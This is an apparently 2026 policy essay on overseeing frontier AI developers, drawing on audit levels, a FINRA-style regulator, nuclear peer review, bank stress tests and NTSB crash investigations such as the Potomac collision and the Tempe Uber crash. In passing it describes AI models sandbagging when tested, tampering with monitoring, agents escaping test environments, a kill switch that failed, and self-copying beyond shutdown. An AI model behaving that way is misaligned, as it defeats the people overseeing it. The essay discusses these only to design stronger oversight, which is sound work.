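| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system from outside, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
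| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

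At level 1, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and report no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff had followed the release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could say that the company had disclosed every training run above an agreed size. The auditor would check this by accounting for the company's computing power, much as a financial auditor traces cash.

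Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year with investment, and that levels 3 and 4 might be feasible during 2027 if serious spending began soon.

The Accord does not specify an audit level, and this omission matters more than the deadline for hiring. It calls for an auditor to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor can't really establish that by sending prompts to a model for three weeks. That takes logs, records of decisions and interviews, which auditors get little of below level 2. A company could still buy a level 1 audit and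 truthfully say that an independent auditor had found no serious problems.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. On that view, an annual audit like the one in Illinois suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but is a poor check on a model's settings, which need automated monitoring between audits.

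KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit two weeks before the bank collapsed, which is a reason to doubt that private audits can replace supervision. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, rules to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor and, from level 3, payment from someone other than the company under audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron.

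### The plan for a brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. It is much stronger than a trade association because the law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, and because the SEC approves its rules and oversees its work.

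On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering one (Eastland and Cook, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, republished by Business Standard). According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The report left open how the body would be funded and what the SEC would do.

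That version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. An article by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Bessent's tone had also changed by September, when he told a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

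The three companies carried on without the government. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, given that a centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing. Nobody has said how it would enforce anything. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

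The July plan shrank into two weaker arrangements. The Accord has wider membership than the standards body, since Zuckerberg and Huang signed it five days after The Information's story, but it has no regulator. The standards body would have staff and rules, but membership would be voluntary for now. Neither includes an equivalent of the SEC, whose role in the FINRA model made membership compulsory and gave someone outside the industry the final decision.

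### Capture and expertise

The obvious objection is that the companies would be writing their own rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had a similar worry about Amodei's request for a narrow waiver of competition law to let developers coordinate on safety. He warned that people could see it as "moat digging". Standards that cost $50 million a year to meet would be a minor burden for Google but might put a start-up out of business. Capture can also produce rules so weak that every member already complies with them.

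The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose debt they rated. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) also draws on financial history and would allow self-regulators a narrow role under public oversight.

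One argument for industry funding is that the industry has the experts. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be substantial, and would probably have to come mostly from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). This is a serious point, since few of the industry's testers will move for a government salary.

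The case for funding a regulator with industry money doesn't show that the industry should be in charge. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency runs on fees it charges banks, but it has no board on which banks could hold seats. A government agency could similarly charge AI developers a levy and pay its staff well. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a middle course in which developers pay for shared testing equipment, but only funding from neutral sources pays for deciding what counts as safe. This would be harder for the industry to capture than an ordinary self-regulator, and would still let the industry's engineers contribute what they know.

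### The nuclear industry's version

Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power than its critics might expect. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

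Operators took this seriously because another accident anywhere could have shut down all of them. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, as one company's escaped agents have led to demands for rules on the whole industry. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which is close to the nuclear industry's peer review.

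AI developers differ greatly from nuclear operators, though. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing operating advice with distant plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting a competitor would see secrets worth billions of dollars. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that developers coordinated to slow down.

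The institute also had a government regulator behind it. Its teams had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown, when the institute sent the board a damning assessment. An AI standards body with no regulator behind it would be as easy to ignore as the institute was at Peach Bottom before the shutdown.

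Insurance may be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, because an insurer that has to pay for a failure has its own reason to demand a good audit.

### Stress tests and red teams

In a bank stress test, the Fed writes a scenario for a crisis, estimates what each bank would lose on its loans and investments, and works out how much capital the bank would have left. In the 2024 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 36% and commercial property prices fell by 40%. The Fed projected that the 31 banks tested would lose nearly $685 billion in total, and that their combined capital would fall from 12.7% of risk-weighted assets to a low of 9.9%. It uses each bank's result to set that bank's capital requirement, so a bad result can force a bank to hold more capital.

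The nearest equivalent to a bank stress test in AI is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They might ask for help with a cyberattack in hundreds of different ways, or give the model a task and an opportunity to cheat. Stress tests and red-teaming are both meant to find weaknesses before a real crisis, but they depend on somebody having thought of that kind of crisis.

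Before 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that stood behind much of the US mortgage market, had to pass a stress test designed by their regulator. The regulator never updated the test's model with newer data on how borrowers behaved, and the test assumed a much smaller fall in house prices than the one that occurred. In July 2008 the regulator's director said that both companies had adequate capital, but the government took them over in September. More recently, the Fed's stress-test scenarios for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, as they usually do, so they would not have revealed the danger that rising rates posed to a bank like Silicon Valley Bank.

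Red-teaming is also difficult because a model, unlike a portfolio of mortgages in a stress test, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. For instance, it may hide what it can do, which testers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues think that looking for sandbagging properly requires access to the model's internals. Red-teaming results are also harder to use. A stress test produces a dollar figure that feeds into a requirement, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations authors write that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models and no agreed way of turning a result into a change in how a company uses one.

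The lesson from banking is that the scenarios should keep changing and that people outside the company should write some of them. The September escapes would be a good basis for the first new scenarios, because tests designed on the assumption that the test environment will hold leave out one kind of failure.

### Bank supervisors already check algorithms

Banks use thousands of models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default, and supervisors had rules for these models long before the current AI boom. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, did not build it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

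The Bank of England's five principles for managing model risk took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank must keep a list of its models and rank them by how much damage an error could do. Its board and a named senior manager must take responsibility. The bank must follow set standards when it builds and uses a model, have independent staff validate it, and either restrict the use of models with known weaknesses or correct for those weaknesses. The principles cover machine-learned models as well as conventional ones.

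The US has moved the other way. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. The gap is strange but easy to explain. SR 11-7 assumes that validators can examine a model's inputs, design and data, but a bank that rents a frontier model from a developer can see very little of these.

These rules apply to the deployer, so they can't directly make a developer safer. They can put pressure on the developer, because a bank that has to validate a model before using it for lending has a reason to ask the developer for evidence. Effective challenge would also improve the Accord, which says that each company will "empower" an internal team. A bank examiner would also ask whether that team has ever stopped anything.

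### Staff, numbers and the will to act

Finding qualified people to supervise AI companies would be harder than finding the money. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six signatories would cost $30 million, which is trivial for companies of their size. But a supervisor would need specialists in security, biology and machine learning at several companies at once. A good agency could still be small, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 4,000 banks. It would also need some ordinary examiners. A former bank examiner could check whether a company followed its own release procedure, since that takes persistence and a knowledge of how organisations behave.

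Measurement is a harder problem, because AI has no equivalent of bank capital, a single number that triggers legal steps when it falls too low. Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the size of a training run, not the safety of the resulting model. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but models soon reach the top scores. Requiring developers to hold money or insurance against claims would help to pay victims, but it would not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

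Capital cushions banks against losses, and the best substitute for AI companies may be a measure of how well a company could cope when a model misbehaves. It would cover how long the company takes to notice, how long it takes to shut the model down, and whether the shutdown works when tried without warning. The kill switch that failed in September would have scored over two hours. Supervisors could measure this in regular drills and set a limit, as they make banks hold enough cash to get through a run. The measure would be incomplete because a model could do great damage in a minute, or copy itself somewhere the switch doesn't reach. But official capital ratios were incomplete too, and did not reflect the losses at Silicon Valley Bank.

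That failure is also the best evidence on whether supervisors would act. The examiners had legal powers, access to the bank and a long list of findings, and they still waited. An AI supervisor would be under more pressure to wait, because its evidence would be less certain and the companies are central to the US contest with China. The FDIC has a routine for closing a bank with little disruption to customers, but nobody has a comparable plan for the hospitals and software firms that depend on a frontier model. A regulator whose only strong measure is to switch off the model will be reluctant to do so.

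A supervisor would be more likely to act if it could take smaller steps. It could limit what a company's internal agents may connect to, stop the company from starting a larger training run until it had fixed a finding, or make it keep an older model available as a fallback. Congress could tie some of these steps to missed deadlines or failed shutdown drills, as it tied restrictions on banks to falling capital in 1991, so that an examiner could act without being certain of disaster.

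## How do transport accident investigators work?

Most countries give the investigation of aircraft crashes to a separate agency that neither licenses aircraft nor directs air traffic, whereas bank supervisors usually review their own work after a bank fails. The international rules for these crash investigations are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. If an Indian airline's French-built jet crashes in Kenya, Kenya leads, and French and Indian investigators can take part.

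Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of these inquiries is to prevent future accidents. Investigators therefore look for causes without assigning blame or liability. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) makes the same principle law in the European Union. In the United States, the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident and some rail, road, waterway and pipeline accidents.

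### From the first call to the final report

An investigation starts when someone reports an accident. In the EU, anyone involved who knows of an air accident must notify the investigators without delay. "Involved" covers the owner, the crew, mechanics, designers, air traffic controllers and the regulator's own staff. The duty also applies to serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, such as when two aircraft avoid a collision only because a pilot swerves.

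Until investigators arrive, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people or make the site safe. The lead investigator can go straight to the site, take control of the flight recorders, question witnesses and read the records of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. Prosecutors may be running their own inquiry. The safety investigators need a judge's agreement before any laboratory test that would destroy evidence, but under European Union rules they can go ahead if the judge has not agreed within two weeks.

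Airliners carry one recorder for data such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and another for sound from the cockpit. Sound recordings proved useful after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. The controller had told the helicopter's crew that the airliner was "circling" towards a different runway, and later told them to "pass behind" it. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the helicopter's recorder showed that the crew received neither phrase. Poor reception cut out the first, and somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during the second. With only the control tower's tape, investigators might have concluded that the crew ignored an instruction.

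The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows experts through what it calls the party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturers, the unions and others to send technical staff, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The FAA, which runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to. The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis.

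An engineer who designed a part knows more about it than any outsider and can fix a fault long before the final report. But the engineer's employer may face lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the RAND Corporation warned about this conflict and recommended that the board make more use of independent experts. The NTSB can expel a party that breaks its rules. In 2011 it removed American Airlines from an inquiry into a jet that had run off a runway, because the airline had downloaded data from a recorder before handing the recorder over. No data was missing, but the NTSB wanted to be the first to see it.

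The NTSB publishes its evidence in a public docket before it reaches a conclusion. The docket can run to thousands of pages of interviews, test results and transcripts, but US law forbids the board to release cockpit audio. The docket lets outsiders check the board's reasoning, which they could not do in September 2026 with the full Starling report on Silicon Valley Bank.

The board's members then discuss the staff's draft in a public meeting and vote on the findings, the recommendations and a statement of probable cause. Annex 13 and EU law both set a 12-month target for the final report. Complicated cases often take longer, and EU investigators who miss the target must publish an update on each anniversary of the accident.

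The recipient of a safety recommendation must reply to it but doesn't have to follow it. In the European Union, the recipient has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate. In the United States, the FAA also has 90 days to answer the NTSB. The NTSB labels each recommendation open or closed and each response acceptable or unacceptable, and publishes the result.

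### Powers and limits

The NTSB can issue subpoenas and ask a federal court to enforce them, but it can't write rules, fine anybody or ground an aircraft. Firms find it easier to cooperate with investigators who can't punish them. EU law also separates investigators from regulators. Regulators may advise an investigation, visit the site and receive documents, but they must stay out of meetings to determine the causes or draft the recommendations.

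Subpoena power has not guaranteed cooperation. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information during the Washington investigation, even after agreeing to provide it.

Independence also depends on who appoints the investigators. The president nominates the NTSB's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The board was short of members again in August 2026, when *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it would be down to three in October unless a seat was filled.

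Witnesses would say less if their words could be used to sue or prosecute them. US law therefore bars people from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. In Europe, witness statements, investigators' notes and cockpit recordings can be used only for safety investigations, unless a court decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

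Investigators name firms and agencies. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Washington collision, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path". Most readers would call that blame, but the statement doesn't make the FAA legally liable. A court would have to decide that separately.

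### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

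The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic fills in a form with their name and address at the top and describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call the reporter to ask questions, then send back the part with the name and keep no copy. They put the anonymous report in a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

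In return, the FAA won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if it learns about the mistake some other way, provided that the reporter sent the form within ten days and has broken no rule in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, engineers and ground staff to report within 72 hours any event on a long list that may pose a significant risk, including near collisions and structural defects. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer finds a real or potential danger, it must send its first analysis within 30 days of the original report, and should normally finish within three months. People can report other concerns voluntarily through a separate channel,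 and national databases don't record names.

The regulation also defines "just culture", under which front-line staff should not be punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. For example, a controller who mishears an altitude and reports it should be safe from discipline, unlike one who turns off an alarm to watch a film. Authorities also agree not to prosecute unintentional breaches that they know about only because somebody reported them, although national criminal law can override this.

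Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may be growing, or staff may have become more willing to report it. Radar measurements don't depend on that willingness. Washington had plenty of reports and radar measurements.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita and an army Black Hawk on a training flight collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died.

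The helicopter was following Route 4, an official path along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, close to the eastern bank, would have passed about 75 feet below a landing jet. The route's designers had not meant it to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, although several army pilots thought it did. Safety depended on helicopter crews seeing and avoiding the jets. The Black Hawk's crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight. They were wearing night-vision goggles with a narrow field of view, and the jet was one of five approaching against the lights of the city. The recordings suggest that the crew never knew a collision was coming. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

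One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes at the time, although the tower had enough staff to split the job. The NTSB looked beyond that controller and the helicopter's crew to ask why the route was there and what the FAA had known about it.

| Source of data | What it contained about the area around the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by pilots | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 |
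| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | About 15 instructions a month to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 |
| The FAA's automatic risk detector | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 390 times a month | October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Radar tracks for Routes 1 and 4 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 |

The FAA had at least partial access to all of this, but nobody there had used the radar tracks to look for close encounters. Its risk detector produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the officials who checked them classed none as a near collision. They were looking mainly for broken rules, and most of these flights had broken none. The army knew even less. It didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew above the maximum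 height.

A pattern in old data is easy to see once you know where the crash happened. The European Union regulation warns about this kind of hindsight and asks governments not to prosecute safety analysts whose decisions were reasonable at the time. Most of the 390 monthly encounters were routine flights under the rules then in force, so an analyst could not have known from the figure alone which route to close.

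But the tower's own controllers had identified the danger before the accident. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The FAA did neither, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused, saying that hotspots were for traffic on the ground. FAA rules called for a yearly review of the route, but the agency could produce no record of one.

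The reporting system had therefore worked for controllers, who filed 520 safety reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators that they were comfortable doing so. The problem was higher up the organisation. Some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would only talk to the NTSB once her retirement was final. At the public hearing, the NTSB had to seat FAA managers away from their subordinates because it feared the managers were influencing the answers. A formal just culture policy can encourage staff to report dangers without ensuring that managers act on the reports, for example by closing a busy route.

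### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and before its final report. It recommended closing that stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use and giving helicopters an alternative route. Three days later the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether, so the NTSB closed the first recommendation, recording that the FAA had done more than it asked.

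Just under a year after the collision, the board approved 74 findings and 50 further recommendations, including 33 for the FAA and eight for the army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). By September the board had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Shepardson's *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (2026). The FAA had carried out or was working on some of the rest. For example, it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four of six large cities.

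The biggest dispute is over a technology called ADS-B. Since 2020, aircraft in busy US airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and shows them to pilots, since 2008, but it is still optional. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In for air tours in crowded areas. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate.

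An NTSB simulation found that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The warning they actually received came about 20 seconds before impact and was only "Traffic, traffic". The final report is more careful than Homendy was with senators, and concludes only that better information "could have enabled them to take earlier action". That caution seems right, because the pilots were busy with a late change of runway. But 40 extra seconds is a long time in a cockpit, and the case for the equipment doesn't depend on certainty about this one flight.

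The FAA has a reason to be slower than the NTSB. It has to consider what equipment would cost thousands of aircraft owners and whether the money would save more lives elsewhere, whereas an investigator can recommend whatever would have helped. This is a good argument for keeping recommendations non-binding, but a weaker excuse for 18 years of delay, especially since an FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported such a requirement. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in July 2026 that the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers, according to Shepardson's *Selon le NTSB américain, un tiers des réponses de la FAA*, a fuller French version of the Reuters story.

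Congress has taken a while to legislate. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In and restrict the exemption that lets military aircraft avoid broadcasting their position. In February the House voted 264 to 133 for it, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that its fast-track procedure required. In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 to 10. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), this bill left the FAA to set the standards for ADS-B and gave the military more exemptions. The military worries that anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow an aircraft that broadcasts its position.

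In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the NTSB said that a revised version of the less strict bill, the ALERT Act, would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. It also found that the Black Hawk's failure to broadcast had not contributed to this collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B In receiver. Stricter rules for military aircraft would matter more once other pilots have these receivers.

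On 17 November 2026 negotiators from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. They still had not settled the military provisions in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The army had postponed its plan to restart training flights near the airport in December and was aiming for January. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to start again.

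### How much safer has investigation made flying?

Airline travel has become far safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death from an accident or attack fell roughly fortyfold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Before the Washington collision, US passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a crash that killed more than one person.

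The improvement has been less steady on some measures. The European Union regulation of 2014 described the rate of fatal accidents in civil aviation as "fairly constant over the last decade". Its main reason for collecting more reports of near misses was that learning from crashes alone was bringing diminishing returns. This is compatible with Barnett and Reig Torra's finding, because they measured deaths per passenger on airlines, while civil aviation also includes small private aircraft. Fatal crashes are also now so rare in Europe that a single bad year can hide a trend.

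Accident investigation is only part of the reason flying has become safer. Jet engines are much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines had commercial reasons to want them. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Automation has prevented many errors, though it has caused some new ones, as on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Yet many of these improvements came out of investigations. After the 1974 crash near Dulles, the FAA made airlines install a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. An engineer, Don Bateman, had already invented it, but few airlines had to carry it until the crash. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel over Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem and failed to act on his crew's warnings. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen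 and junior crew members to speak up, and airlines around the world now teach this. In each case an investigation gave the regulator or the airlines a reason to act, so neither change was due to technology or training alone.

Nobody has a good way to measure how much investigators have contributed to airline safety, because no country has run a large airline industry without them. The closest comparison is private flying in the United States, where the NTSB also investigates crashes, usually in less depth, and publishes what it learns. The fatal accident rate in private flying fell from about 1.5 per 100,000 flight hours around 1990 to just under one in the early 2020s, a much smaller improvement than the airlines made. Private pilots often fly decades-old aircraft, train less than airline pilots and pay for new equipment themselves. Airlines have safety departments whose job is to read the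 NTSB's reports, and a regulator that can order the airlines to act on them.

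## Could AI failures be investigated as transport accidents are?

The NTSB has already investigated a death in which software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The car's detailed records survived, so the inquiry shows what investigators can learn about an algorithm from such evidence.

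### The Tempe crash

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

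The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer stop in time within the braking limits Uber had set. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

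The operator told investigators that she had put her phone in her purse and been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet logged no input from her at that time, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

Investigators could also check Uber's data against a second source, because Volvo's recorders had stored the last few seconds. Volvo then simulated 20 versions of the woman's path to see what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber had switched that braking off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also simulated the crash with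 newer software, which braked in time. These results are useful, but each company ran its own simulation, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The software's confusion appears in the findings but not in the probable cause. Everybody expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so safety depended on the backups. Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking, cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and rarely checked the videos of its operators. It had no safety division. Several operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, so people at Uber had seen the situation the software could not handle.

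The board made six recommendations. It asked Arizona to have experts review each company's safety plan before allowing tests, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety assessments and then to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March and kept the assessments voluntary, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. Uber had already restored the second operator and left Volvo's braking on when it resumed road tests in December 2018, almost a year before the final report.

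The NTSB has since begun to investigate self-driving cars before anybody is hurt. In January 2026 it opened an inquiry into Waymo's robotaxis, which had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 19 times in one school year. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to fix the problem, but the school district recorded more cases afterwards. Because the cars share software, a mistake by one is evidence about the whole fleet, which is rarely true of a mistake by a human driver.

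### Evidence in place of wreckage

When a frontier model fails, there is no wreckage for investigators to examine. Much of the recent concern is about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the causes of their failures into problems with the system itself, problems in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page) and errors in how the system handled the task. The final output alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, so the table lists what else an investigator would need.

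| Evidence | What the NTSB had in Tempe | Rule needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | The version number of the software, which the rest of the fleet of that model also used | Developers keep every version they run, with the dates of use |
| Prompts and action logs | Sensor data, the system's decisions and video of the operator | Companies keep logs for a fixed period and stop deleting them after an incident |
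| System configuration | Braking limits, and the fact that Volvo's braking was off | Developers and deployers keep dated records of instructions, tools, permissions and filters |
| Power to rerun the case | A playback of the data, and simulations by Uber and Volvo | Investigators can run the saved version themselves |
| Access to staff | Interviews with the operator, her colleagues and her supervisor | Investigators can subpoena staff, and companies may not punish them for talking |

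Rerunning a case is harder with a language model because it chooses each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how servers process requests can change the result. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment in 3 of 200 reruns. Investigators remove a suspect instruction, run the agent 200 more times and see no escapes. They may have found the cause, but if the instruction made no difference and the true escape rate is 1.5%, 200 runs would still produce no escapes about 5% of the time. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The rule should require developers to save the settings that control randomness and to provide enough computing power for thousands of runs. Investigators should report how often the failure recurs, since a single rerun proves very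 little.

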